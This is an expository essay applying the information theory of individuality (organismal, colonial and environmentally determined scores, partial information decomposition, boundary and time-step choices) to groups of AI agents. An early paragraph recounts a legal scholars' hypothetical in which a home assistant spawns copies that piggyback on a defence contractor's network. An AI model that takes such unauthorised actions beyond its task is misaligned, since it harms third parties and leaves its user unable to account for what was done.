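# Organismal, colonial and environmentally determined individuality in groups of AI agents

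## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. It can run commands, search the web, edit files or start other programs. Developers now often run agents in groups. When many agents work together, are they one individual, many or none, and what could an observer measure to tell? *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to answer such questions for living things and anything else that changes over time. The theory grades a thing by how well its present state predicts its next one. It distinguishes organismal, colonial and environmentally determined individuality by how the thing's surroundings contribute to that prediction.

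Lawyers have a practical reason to count AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, while a cluster of small, cheap agents probes the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and the householder cannot establish which program approved the routing. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, since they began identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues need an answer because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever did the harm, and they look for stable units with coherent goals. Krakauer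 and colleagues' theory needs only a record of states over time, so an observer can apply it to a group of programs without first deciding what goals they have. Because the theory leaves goals out, a score alone cannot determine who should be held liable.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a guessing game to study a related question, namely when a group of language models is merely a collection and when it is an integrated collective. His measures concern how the agents combine with one another, whereas the theory of individuality compares a candidate, which may be one agent or a whole group, with everything around it.

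### Why biologists met the problem first

In many ant species most workers never reproduce, and the colony as a whole does not replicate either. The colony still lasts and adapts to changing conditions because a minority breeds and the majority works. One could count the ant, the colony, or both as individuals. Viruses also complicate the idea of an individual. Outside a cell, a virus is a protein shell around a largely inert genome, which encodes only a small fraction of the proteins needed to build new viruses; the host cell supplies the rest. The active virus thus consists largely of host material, yet it replicates, adapts and keeps its own identity. Microbial mats, which are loose layered communities of microbes, have no firm edge. Human individuality is also less clear than it looks, because one body contains 37 trillion microbes and 30 trillion human cells, according to a count cited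 by Krakauer and colleagues.

Two familiar criteria for individuality, having a membrane and being able to replicate, fail on these cases. A membrane separates a cell from its surroundings, but Krakauer and colleagues suspect that membranes are solutions that particular systems found to the problem of holding together. Other systems, such as ant colonies, hold together without one. Requiring replication would exclude a colony's sterile workers. The Santa Fe Institute's *What is an individual?* (2020), a press release on the paper, presents replication as one of many strategies for carrying order into the future, which lets biologists ask what replication contributes. Both criteria look even worse for a group of AI agents, because the group has no membrane and anyone with access to an agent's program can copy it.

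Krakauer and colleagues compare identifying individuals to telling figure from ground in a picture. They say a good method should let visitors to an exoplanet pick out the individuals there while knowing almost nothing in advance about the local form of life. Biologists also use other criteria, such as the immune system's distinction between self and non-self, but these require knowledge the visitors would lack.

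They propose that individuals are aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They take it as evidence of an individual when nearly as much information as possible passes from one moment to the next. Individuality in this sense is a matter of degree, can occur at any level of organisation, from molecules to cultures, and can be nested, as cells are in bodies. In a group of AI agents, a single agent, its team and the company that runs the team can therefore each have a score, and "one or many?" need not have a single answer. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, Krakauer counts companies, cities, artificial intelligence and even theories among the possible individuals.

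### Bits, with a coin

"Carrying information" has an exact meaning here, which Claude Shannon gave it in 1948. The starting point is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable takes its possible states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because nobody learns anything by looking at it.

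Now lay a second coin beside a fair one and turn it to match, but let the copying go wrong one time in ten. Before looking at the original, an observer is as uncertain about the copy as about any fair coin: 1 bit. After looking, the observer expects a match with probability 0.9, and the uncertainty that remains is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits. Looking at the original has removed 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. That is the mutual information between the two coins:

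I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) stands for the uncertainty about Y that remains once one knows X. It comes out the same in either direction. A perfect copy would keep the full bit and an unrelated coin would keep none. A loss of almost half a bit may look severe for a copy that is right nine times in ten, but the observer does not know *which* tenth is wrong.

This number shrinks with each step. A copy of the copy, made with the same error rate, carries 0.320 bits about the first coin, and after ten rounds of copying less than a hundredth of a bit remains. The length of a time step therefore affects every score, and Krakauer and colleagues warn that regularities may disappear over very short or very long intervals.

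The number also depends on how the thing being copied behaves. If the original coin lands heads 90% of the time, the same copying process transmits only 0.211 bits, because there was less uncertainty to remove. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) raises this as a limitation of the theory, whose scores reflect the distribution of the observed states as well as the mechanism that produces them. Something that never changes scores zero even though it persists perfectly, because there is no uncertainty about its future for its past to remove.

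The last tool is conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), which counts the bits that X removes about Y for an observer who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

Conditioning on Z can raise or lower the amount of information the original gives about the copy. Suppose Z is a log that records, for every copy, whether the error occurred. The log alone doesn't help an observer guess the copy, which is heads half the time whether or not an error occurred. But the log and the original together determine the copy, so for an observer who has the log, the original gives 1 bit of information about the copy, up from 0.531. If Z were instead a photograph of the original coin, the original would add nothing to what the observer already knew, and the figure would fall from 0.531 to 0.

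The same example shows an ambiguity on which the whole theory turns. The original and the log together supply 1 bit about the copy, and there are two correct ways to divide the credit:

- start with the original, which gives 0.531 bits, and then add what the log contributes on top, 0.469 bits;
- start with the log, which gives 0 bits, and then add what the original contributes on top, 1 bit.

Both accounts are correct, but they differ in which source is credited first. For individuality, the original coin corresponds to the present state of a candidate individual, the log to the present state of its surroundings, and the copy to the candidate's next state. With these substitutions, the three measures of individuality are terms in the two sums.

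### The system and its environment

Krakauer and colleagues divide the variables they observe into a system S, which is the candidate individual, and an environment E, which is everything else in the model. At each time step, the system takes a new state S′ with probabilities that depend on the present states of both S and E, and the environment takes a new state E′ in the same way. Two probability tables, one for updating S and one for updating E, and a distribution over starting states define the whole process. The probability of any history is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all its updates.

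In this set-up, the past can influence later steps only through the present states of S and E, so an observer who knows both gains nothing from knowing their earlier states. All memory must therefore be inside S or E, which is easy to overlook when applying the set-up to software. If a group of agents uses a database and the modeller leaves it out of both, old entries will affect later steps in a way the model does not include, and the scores will be wrong.

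The observer chooses where to draw the boundary between the system S and its environment E, since the mathematics does not fix it, and can repeat the calculation with a different boundary. Krakauer and colleagues propose keeping the divisions that score well and checking whether familiar units such as cells and organisms are among them. With AI agents, the boundary could enclose one agent, all the agents, or the agents together with their files.

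### Three designs of agent group

Drawing that boundary sensibly requires knowing what lasts from one step to the next. A language model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and they don't change in ordinary use. Its context window is the text it works from at a given moment, which includes instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. That text grows and changes during a run and is lost afterwards unless someone stores it. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes an isolated language model as an inert artefact and reserves the word "agentic" for a model with persistent memory, tools and a degree of self-direction. Agent groups differ mostly in where that memory is stored.

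In an orchestrator-worker system, a lead agent keeps the plan, hands out subtasks and collects the results. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement centralised, with a core agent as "central planner". Each worker usually starts with a fresh context, and that context normally ends with its task. The group therefore loses anything a worker found but didn't report. The main thing that persists is the orchestrator's context window, which holds the plan and whatever the reports added.

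A copy swarm consists of many instances of one model running at the same time. All the copies have the same persistent weights, but each has its own context window, which starts to differ from the others as soon as the copies read different things. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) asks whether every copy of a set of weights would be the same person, and what would follow if one copy were trained a little further. Weights that never change during the period of observation have no entropy, so they contribute nothing to the mutual information between successive states, even though shared weights are the first reason most people think of for why a swarm might be one individual. An observer who applies the information theory therefore has to look at what varies, which in a swarm means the contexts and any messages between copies.

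The members of a tool-mediated team coordinate mainly by reading and changing shared files, tickets, boards or databases. For example, one agent marks a ticket as done, and another later sees this and takes the next one. The files persist while the agents may come and go, and a replacement with an empty context can pick up the work from the record. Where the team's boundary is drawn is unusually important, because the files hold most of the team's memory and can count either as part of the team or as part of its surroundings.

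### Where the theory came from

The theory comes partly from a chapter on viruses, *Viral individuality and limitations of the life concept* (Krakauer and Zanotto, 2009), which called the mutual information between successive states of a system "autonomy". (Later papers cite the chapter as 2006, but a library record dates its publication by MIT Press to 2009.) Krakauer called a virus that consists largely of its host's machinery a "chimerical individual".

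The other root is in systems theory and robotics. Bertschinger's talk abstract, *Autonomy and closure*, mentions the practical problem of building a robot with real behavioural autonomy. In 2006 he and his colleagues defined informational closure. A system is closed if, once its present state is known, knowing the state of its environment doesn't help predict its next state. Closure can be trivial, as when the system and environment have nothing to do with each other. It is non-trivial when the environment does predict the system's next state, but the system's present state already contains that information. For example, daylight predicts when an animal wakes, but so does the animal's body clock. In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai (2020) explain that Bertschinger and his colleagues hoped to use this idea to capture what it is to model an environment,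 without finding an explicit model inside the system. Biehl and Kanai tried the measure on a process that learns the odds of a random source by counting outcomes. Its non-trivial closure grew without limit as the counts accumulated, but the process never became fully closed because each new outcome still brought in new information.

Also in 2006, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues wrote a working paper with two rival measures of autonomy. The first, for a system that cannot affect its environment, conditions on the environment's history. The second, for a system that fully controls its environment, is the plain mutual information between the system's successive states. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost published a developed version as *Autonomy* (2008). They added that the first measure also misleads when system and environment act in combination, as the coin and the log do, and they proposed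 a causal measure for when the observer knows how the parts interact. If system and environment influence each other and the observer doesn't know how, the data can't establish which of them caused a given correlation.

The two lines of work met in a 2014 preprint, *The Information Theory of Individuality*, in which Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues applied autonomy and closure to biological individuals. They did not yet name three kinds of individuality, and they expected to identify colonies by the *difference* between the two autonomy measures. By 2020, Krakauer and colleagues had given the name "colonial" to one of those measures. They had also adopted a finer division of information, which separates what the system and environment each supply alone from what they supply only together.

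*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski 2026) continues work on the theory, starting from the problem of exact copies, which does not arise when one scores a single candidate at a time. Two identical objects have identical contents, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart. Doubrovinski proposes altering one object and tracking the effects. If the alteration changes that object's future but not the other's, there are two objects.

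## How the three kinds are defined

An observer of the copied coin could divide one bit of information between the original and the log in two correct ways. Krakauer and colleagues make the same two divisions for any system S and environment E, and three of the resulting terms are their measures of individuality. The quantity they divide is the information that the present states of S and E together give about the system's next state S′:

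I(S′;S,E) = H(S′) − H(S′|S,E).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains when both present states are known. Within the model it is noise, and none of the three measures includes it.

### Dividing the total in two ways

Suppose the observer looks at the system first. The uncertainty about S′ falls from H(S′) to H(S′|S), and a look at the environment then lowers it to H(S′|S,E). Each fall is a mutual information, so

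I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S) = A* + nC.

Looking at the environment first gives a different pair of terms with the same sum:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E) = I(S′;E) + A.

Organismal individuality, A*, is what the system's present state tells about its next state. Environmental determination, nC, is what the environment adds for an observer who already knows the system's state. Colonial individuality, A, is what the system's state adds for an observer who already knows the environment's. The letters nC come from the 2014 preprint, where they stood for the degree to which a system is *not closed*. The remaining term, I(S′;E), has no name, but it follows from the other three because both sums equal the same total:

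A* + nC = A + I(S′;E).

For the coin and its log, this reads 0.531 + 0.469 = 1 + 0.

The two sums differ in how they credit information that the system and environment share. Suppose an agent's context contains the status of a ticket, the ticket board shows the same status, and neither is about to change. Either one predicts what the context will contain at the next step. The system-first sum credits the agent with all of this information, because the board adds nothing new, while the environment-first sum credits it all to the board. Krakauer and colleagues call the system-first account "endogenous determination" and expect A* to be high when a system largely controls its environment. In 2014 they called it "genomic determination". They call the environment-first account "environmentally driven".

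When nC is zero, the system is informationally closed, though the environment may affect it. The agent could reread the board at every step and still be closed, as long as its own context already predicts what it will read.

The preprint also derives a link between closure and memory. All memory in the model is in S or E, so if the system's earlier states improve predictions of its next state beyond what its present state allows, the improvement must come from traces those earlier states left in the environment. The preprint's equations imply that nC is at least as large as this improvement. A group of agents that forgets its work but leaves notes in a file outside its boundary will therefore have an nC above zero whenever old notes affect what it does next.

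Colonial individuality has its own complication because A conditions only on the environment's present state. Suppose a queue has two slots. At each step a random bit from outside enters the front slot, the bit that was there moves to the back, and the oldest bit drops out. A is 1 bit for this queue, even though everything in it came from outside, because the queue's present state predicts the next content of the back slot and the environment's present state does not. If the observer also conditions on the environment's previous state, A falls to 0. The 2014 preprint extends the measure to longer environmental histories, and adding history can lower A but never raise it. This matters for language-model agents because their context windows contain mostly text that arrived from elsewhere a few steps earlier.

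### Shared, unique and complementary information

The ticket and the coin show why the two sums disagree. With the ticket, either source alone is enough, and with the coin, part of the information appears only when an observer has both sources. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, treats these as different kinds of information. It splits what S and E tell about S′ into four parts:

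- shared information, which either S or E gives alone;
- information unique to S;
- information unique to E;
- complementary information, which appears only when both are known.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, define the parts by where each belongs. Shared information is part of I(S′;S), of I(S′;E) and of the total. Information unique to S is part of I(S′;S) and of the total, and complementary information is part of the total alone. Hence

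I(S′;S) = shared + unique to S,

I(S′;E) = shared + unique to E,

and the total is the sum of all four. Subtracting I(S′;S) from the total gives nC, and subtracting I(S′;E) gives A. The three measures become:

A* = shared + unique to S,

A = complementary + unique to S,

nC = complementary + unique to E.

A* and nC have no part in common and together make up the whole total. A overlaps with both of them.

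Krakauer and colleagues give each part a biological meaning. Shared information is adaptive, in that the organism has come to match its surroundings. Unique information is memory, held by the system or by the environment. Complementary information is regulatory and arises from continuing interaction between the two. On their account, a well-adapted organism has a high A* because it shares much information with its environment and also holds much private information. Microbes share little information with their environment and depend more on regulation, so A is a better measure for them.

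The difference between the organismal and colonial scores is non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC. Information unique to S cancels, leaving

NTIC = A* − A = shared − complementary.

NTIC also equals I(S′;E) − nC, so it is high in cases of non-trivial closure, such as the animal whose body clock already contains the information in daylight about its waking. Krakauer and colleagues read NTIC as a balance between nature and nurture. A high value means the system carries information about its environment innately, and as the value falls, more of that information has to come from continuing interaction.

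The formula does not justify the word "innately", because shared information is information the system already has when the step begins, whether it was born with it or picked it up one step earlier. A value of zero is ambiguous, because it can mean either no shared or complementary information or large, equal amounts of both. The 2014 preprint proposed this difference as a way to identify colonies, but its prose has the direction wrong. It says synergy should make A* − A high, although synergy makes it smaller under the preprint's own formula. The present colonial score, A, does rise with complementary information. *Community First Theory* (Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi, 2026) interprets a positive NTIC to mean that a cell predicts itself beyond what its community explains, but that describes A.

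### Five one-bit cases

The smallest possible systems, with a single bit each, show how the scores behave. The values below follow from the definitions. "Random" means that the environment's bit is set by a separate fair coin toss at each step, and "S xor E" is 1 when S and E differ and 0 when they match.

| Case | A* | A | nC | NTIC | Part that holds the bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps a private bit frozen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | unique to S |
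| System and environment are frozen in the same state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | shared |
| The system copies a random environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | unique to E |
| S′ = S xor E, with a random environment | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | complementary |
| S′ is pure noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Frozen bits can score above zero in the table, even though they never change, because the theory measures Shannon information over ensembles, as Doubrovinski notes. The table assumes many runs, half with the bit frozen at 0 and half with it frozen at 1, and an observer who doesn't know in advance which kind of run this is. In one long record of a single run, the frozen bits would score 0 throughout, but a bit that flips about once in a thousand steps would still have an A* of 0.989.

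The xor case is like a lamp with a push-button that somebody else presses at random, at half of the steps, and each press switches the lamp from on to off or from off to on. An observer who knows only whether the lamp is on now, or only whether the button is being pressed, can't tell whether the lamp will be on next, but one who knows both can predict it perfectly. Once either is known, the other adds a full bit of information, so A and nC are both 1 although the total is only 1 bit. The scores therefore cannot be read as shares of a whole, and one system can score the maximum on two of them at once, as both the lamp and the private bit do. Because the scores are overlapping measurements of one thing, the question of which of the three kinds a system *is* may have no answer.

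The coin from the earlier example lies between the private bit and the lamp. If nobody ever presses the button, the lamp is a private bit that never changes. If somebody presses it one time in ten, the lamp has the coin's scores of A* = 0.531, A = 1 and nC = 0.469. If they press it half the time, it has the lamp's scores in the table. As presses increase from none to one in two, organismal individuality falls and environmental determination rises by the same amount, while colonial individuality stays at 1 bit.

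A follower with no memory has the same A* and nC as that coin, 0.531 and 0.469. At each step it copies an environment that changes only one time in ten, so its present state is a fair guide to its next one. Only the colonial score, A, differs. It is 0 for the follower, which takes its whole state from the environment, while the coin keeps its own state apart from occasional disturbances. Researchers who relied on A* alone could not tell the two apart, which is a reason to look also at the scores that take the environment into account. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) does this in a supplement to its A* results for simulated species.

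The follower also shows the weakness of the nature-and-nurture reading. Its NTIC of 0.531 should mean that nature dominates, yet it acquired its only bit one step ago.

### Popular accounts and the formulas

Quanta Magazine gives a simpler, popular account of the three kinds. It describes an organismal individual as strongly self-organising, with nearly all the information that defines it internal and based on its own earlier states. Colonial individuals, such as an ant colony or a spider's web, are "partially scaffolded" by their environment. Environmentally determined individuals, such as tornadoes, depend almost entirely on their environment.

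In the formulas, A* measures how well the system's own earlier state predicts its later state. Information shared with the environment counts in full towards A*, so a system whose every bit is duplicated in its environment can have the highest possible organismal score. The follower, which stores nothing for itself, has an A* of more than half a bit. A, the colonial score, leaves out whatever the environment could also have supplied. A system with a large private memory and no contact with its environment would have equally high colonial and organismal scores.

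The term "colonial" is also misleading because none of the scores, including A, depends on how many members the system has. The calculation treats S as one joint state, whether it describes one agent or a thousand, so a single agent can have a high colonial score and a large group can have a high organismal score.

The Santa Fe Institute's press release puts the three kinds on a gradient, from environmentally scaffolded whirlpools through partly scaffolded coral reefs to self-organising organisms. A* and nC do form such a gradient, since they add up to the total, but the colonial score isn't the middle of it. A two-bit system with one bit frozen in the same state as the environment and one bit copied from a random environment has A* = 1 and nC = 1, which puts it halfway along the gradient, but its colonial score is 0. If the frozen bit is replaced with a private one and the copied bit with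 a lamp, A* and nC are still 1 each, but the colonial score rises to 2, the most that two bits allow.

Krakauer told Quanta that an entity like a tornado would fall apart without its scaffolding. The scores can miss this dependence because they come from a record of what happened, not from a test of what would happen without the surroundings. If the weather conditions that sustain a tornado stay constant throughout the record, they have no entropy, so nC is zero and the tornado scores as high on A* as on A. Similarly, a group of agents depends completely on the servers that run its model, but nC won't reflect that dependence if the servers work throughout the period of observation. An observer has to interfere with the group to find out what it could survive.

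Krakauer and colleagues' paper contains a mismatch of this sort between its prose and its formulas, and the formulas are the safer guide where the two disagree. They write that when nC is at its minimum, an individual is completely insensitive to its environment, is in neither the organismal nor the colonial form, and is not in any real sense adaptive. Under the formulas, however, the frozen private bit has an nC of 0 and the maximum score for both forms. A system that rereads an unchanging environment at every step also has an nC of 0, but it is sensitive to that environment, as their remark that closure doesn't require causal independence implies.

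### The dispute over the four parts

In every row of the table, the bit clearly belongs to one part, but most systems are less clear-cut. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the general situation as three equations with four unknowns. The same problem applies to A*, A and nC, because three scores cannot determine four parts.

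Two systems of two bits each illustrate this. The first keeps a private bit frozen and copies its other bit from a random environment, so its information is half unique to S and half unique to E. The second has one bit frozen in the same state as the environment and one bit that behaves like the lamp, so its information is half shared and half complementary. Both systems have A* = 1, A = 1 and nC = 1. Adding I(S′;E) doesn't distinguish them, because its value is determined by the other three.

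Determining the parts requires one more rule, and researchers disagree about which to use. One of the simplest, minimum mutual information, sets the shared part equal to the smaller of I(S′;S) and I(S′;E). Riedl and Rosas call it canonical for Gaussian variables, those that follow a bell curve, but warn that it may not suit other cases, where it still gives an upper limit on shared information. For both two-bit systems, the rule gives one shared bit and one complementary bit. This is right for the duplicated bit and the lamp, but hard to defend for the private bit and the copied one, because that system and its environment have nothing in common. The rule compares only how much information S and E each provide about the next state, regardless of whether that information is the same.

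Even independent sources can arguably share information about the next state. Suppose S and E are independent fair coins, and S′ is 1 only when both are 1 (an AND gate). If either source is 0, S′ must be 0, so when both are 0, either one alone is enough to determine S′. Riedl and Rosas distinguish this *mechanistic* redundancy, which comes from the way the sources produce the result, from redundancy that comes from a correlation between the sources. Whether and how to count mechanistic redundancy is one of the points in dispute.

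Riedl and Rosas work through the AND gate with a different rule, called synergistic disclosure. It measures how much one could reveal about the result while revealing nothing about either input on its own. The best disclosure is whether the inputs match. If they differ, the result is 0, and if they match, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. On average, half a bit of the original 0.811 bits of uncertainty remains, so the complementary part is 0.311 bits. Solving for the other parts with that figure gives the right-hand column below.

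| AND gate, in bits | Minimum mutual information | Synergistic disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.311 | 0.123 |
| Unique to S | 0 | 0.189 |
| Unique to E | 0 | 0.189 |
| Complementary | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| A* | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| nC | 0.500 | 0.500 |

For the same gate, minimum mutual information assigns the system no information of its own, while synergistic disclosure assigns it almost a fifth of a bit.

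A better rule may not settle the matter. Matthias and colleagues prove that no rule for splitting mutual information into parts can keep three properties of ordinary mutual information at once. The first is that no part is negative. The second is that relabelling the states, say from "0 and 1" to "idle and busy", changes nothing. The third is a chain rule for the target, which lets one work out the information about a two-component target one component at a time and add the results. They report no consensus on which properties are essential. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) gives an example with three sources in which no rule that meets a standard set of conditions can make the parts add up to the total. This problem does not arise in the theory of individuality as long as everything outside the boundary counts as a single environment, but it would arise for a modeller who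 separated a team's files from its users' requests and decomposed the information from all three sources.

None of this affects A*, A, nC or NTIC. Each is an ordinary mutual information, or a difference between two of them, and can be calculated from the probabilities of S, E and S′ without a decomposition. Matthias and colleagues require, at minimum, that the parts of any decomposition add up to the mutual informations. A change of rule can therefore only raise the shared and complementary parts and lower both unique parts, all by the same amount, or do the reverse. In A*, A and nC, these changes cancel. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and say that they use the decomposition to support intuition, not to specify the quantities.

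If no part can be negative, the scores also limit the parts. If any one of A*, A, nC and I(S′;E) is zero, both parts that make it up are zero and the scores determine the other two, so the table of one-bit cases could assign each bit to a part without choosing a rule. When none of the four is zero, a nonzero NTIC still sets a minimum for one part. For the AND gate, NTIC is 0.311 − 0.500 = −0.189, so at least 0.189 bits must be complementary under any rule that keeps the parts nonnegative. A positive NTIC likewise guarantees at least that much shared information.

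## What a two-unit model shows, and where the boundary goes

The lamp, the follower and the other one-bit cases obey strict rules. Krakauer and colleagues explore the cases in between using a model in which a system's own past and its environment each influence it with adjustable strength.

The system S and the environment E are single units, each either +1 or −1, and both update at the same moment. The system's next state depends on the sum

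x = δ + αS + βE + γSE,

and it is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ). When x is 0, both states are equally likely. When x is 1, the probability of +1 is 0.881, and when x is 2 it is 0.982. The number α is the strength of the system's memory, because a positive α favours repeating the present state. The number β is the pull of the environment. The product SE is +1 when the two units match and −1 when they differ, so γ measures an effect that depends on both states together. The constant δ would bias the system towards one state, and the calculations below set it to 0. The environment updates by an equation of the same form with its own four numbers.

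Krakauer and colleagues vary α, β and γ in two kinds of environment. The first is random, with its state set by a fair coin toss at every step. The second has a memory of strength 2 (α_E = 2), so it keeps its state at 98% of steps. The system cannot influence either environment. The values below follow from the equations and assume that the pair has run long enough that its starting state no longer matters.

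| Environment | α | β | γ | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0 |
| random | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.669 | 0.714 | 0.055 |
| random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| random | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.870 |
| random | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| with memory | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.705 | 0 | 0.165 |

With γ at 0, Krakauer and colleagues report that organismal and colonial individuals are easiest to detect at high α and β. They add that the two are indistinguishable there, since both scores consist of information unique to the system. In a random environment, the equations support this only where α is well above β. When α and β are equal, A is already clearly higher than A*, and when β is strong but there is no memory, both scores are 0.

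When γ is high, the system behaves like the lamp with the push-button. The colonial score rises, A* falls to nearly 0, and A becomes almost equal to nC. A and nC converge because A* + nC = A + I(S′;E), so A − nC = A* − I(S′;E), and both terms on the right go to 0 when neither unit alone predicts anything. Memory can keep A* well above 0 only if it is about as strong as the joint effect. With γ at 5, raising α to 2 still leaves A* below 0.001 bits.

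Krakauer and colleagues also find that γ lowers the system's entropy. In a random environment, it does so only when all three influences act together. If α, β and γ are all 2, the system spends 96% of its time at −1 and has 0.22 bits of entropy, so none of the three scores can exceed 0.22 bits.

Giving the environment memory changes the results most. A system that only copies this environment has a high A*, an A of 0 and a low nC, whereas the same system in a random environment scored 0 on A* and 0.870 on nC. Because α is 0 in that row, the system retains nothing that affects its next state, and the only thing that changed is how slowly its surroundings vary. Krakauer and colleagues, however, describe the change as adaptation, in which the system internalises what used to flow in from outside. A random environment could not have produced this pattern, because S and E are independent there,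 which guarantees that A is at least as large as A*. A positive NTIC therefore requires the system and environment to be correlated.

### Moving the boundary

In the model, the boundary between the two units is given. With more variables an observer has to choose one, and Krakauer and colleagues work out what happens to each score when a variable moves from the environment into the system. Let D be that variable, D′ its next state, and R whatever remains of the environment. The enlarged system has S and D as its present state and S′ and D′ as its next. Its scores are

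new A* = A* + I(D′;S|S′) + I(S′,D′;D|S),

new A = A + I(S′,D′;D|R) + I(D′;S|R,D,S′),

new nC = nC − I(S′;D|S) + I(D′;R|S,D,S′).

The terms added in the first two lines are mutual informations, which are never negative, so neither A* nor A can fall as the system grows. The third line subtracts the information that D used to supply from outside the system and now supplies from inside. It adds the information that the remaining environment provides about D, which used to pass between two parts of the environment and now crosses the boundary. So nC rises if the added term is larger than the subtracted one, and falls if it is smaller.

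Take the follower from the last row of the table, and call the unit it copies the leader. Add a bystander, a third unit with the same memory as the leader but no contact with either of the others. The formulas give these scores:

| Inside the boundary | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| follower | 0.705 | 0 | 0.165 |
| follower and leader | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0 |
| follower and bystander | 1.575 | 0.870 | 0.165 |
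| all three | 1.830 | 1.830 | 0 |

The boundary that encloses everything has the highest A* and A, even though it includes a bystander unrelated to the other two units. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the two scores cannot locate precise boundaries, and that an observer would need to impose a penalty on size to decide when to stop adding variables. They do not propose a particular penalty, and the choice affects which units are included. In the table, adding the bystander raises A* by 0.870 bits, while adding the leader raises it by 0.255, because the follower already duplicates most of the leader's information. A flat penalty of half a bit per added variable would therefore include the bystander and exclude the leader.

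Environmental determination (nC) distinguishes the leader from the bystander better. It drops to 0 when the boundary is widened to include the leader, but doesn't change when the boundary is widened to include the bystander. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that if individuality rises *and* nC falls, the larger boundary probably captures more of the individual. In this example, using both criteria puts the boundary in the right place. In a network where everything influences everything else a little, however, nC may keep falling until the boundary encloses the whole model and no environment is left.

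Suppose an agent never reads its inbox, which receives one random bit per step from elsewhere in the environment. Moving the inbox inside the boundary raises nC by one bit but leaves A* and A unchanged.

In the 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues are more optimistic about finding a natural stopping point. They recommend expanding the boundary until a further addition no longer improves prediction. They argue that adding metabolism to an organism's motor system should help, while adding a second individual's limbs probably would not. That is right if the target of prediction stays the same, since the second individual's limbs do little to predict the first organism's future. But the formula for A* adds the limbs to the target as well as to the predictor. The limbs help to predict their own future, so A* goes up, as it did with the bystander. Rajpal and colleagues describe an informational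 individual as a subsystem that any addition would make less predictable. Undivided A* can never show that decrease. Their simulation study divides it by the number of species in the group.

### Time steps, coarse-graining and runs

Even with the boundary fixed, the scores depend on other choices, such as the length of the time step, which can change the apparent kind of individuality as well as the amount. Suppose a system stores its state in the environment at every step and takes its next state from what the environment already holds, with both transfers as reliable as the follower's copying. From one step to the next, A* and A are 0 and nC is 0.870, so the system looks environmentally determined. If an observer checks only every second step, A* and A are 0.780 and nC is 0, because the state the system stored has by then returned to it.

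A longer step can also reduce a score to zero. If the observer looks at the randomly pressed lamp only after every second chance to press the button, and records only whether it was pressed at the first of those two chances, A and nC both fall from 1 to 0. Very short steps instead make almost any system seem to preserve itself perfectly, because nothing changes between updates.

Rajpal and colleagues faced this choice with their simulated species. Each step in their model affects only one or two randomly chosen members of the population, and consecutive states are nearly identical, so they recorded the population once per generation. They defined a generation as the average number of steps before everything alive at the start has died. A group of AI agents has no generations, and its members act at different moments, so an observer would have to justify some other interval, such as one message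 or one completed subtask.

Coarse-graining a system means replacing its detailed states with broader ones, for example by recording the topic of an agent's context instead of its full text. This can lower A* but never raise it. An average, for instance, cannot carry more bits about its own future than all its parts together carry about theirs, though it can predict better than any one part. This is compatible with the preprint, where Krakauer and colleagues argue that slowly changing averages predict better than fast, noisy details. In their example, the average density of a protein is more informative about gene expression than any single measurement.

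Coarse-graining the system can raise nC. An animal whose body clock anticipates daylight is informationally closed if the observer records the clock's state, but if the observer records only whether the animal is awake, daylight adds information.

How the observer describes the environment also affects nC and A, but not A*. A coarser description can only lower nC, but it can raise or lower A. If the observer records nothing about the environment, nC is 0 and A equals A* for every system. The follower's colonial score would then rise from 0 to 0.705, and the lamp's would fall from 1 to 0. Rajpal and colleagues reduce the environment of each group of species to a single number, the total population of all the others. Their nC therefore misses any influence that depends on *which* other species are present, except where it shows in the total.

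The observer must also decide whether to take the probabilities from many runs compared at the same moment or from one run followed over time. A frozen bit scores 1 across runs and 0 along a single run, but other units can score higher along a single run. For example, suppose a unit with no memory is +1 at 90% of steps in the first half of every run and at 10% in the second half. Across many runs, its state at one moment doesn't help predict its next state. In a single record pooled over time, successive states usually come from the same half and match 82% of the time, which gives an A* of 0.320 entirely because the odds change between halves.

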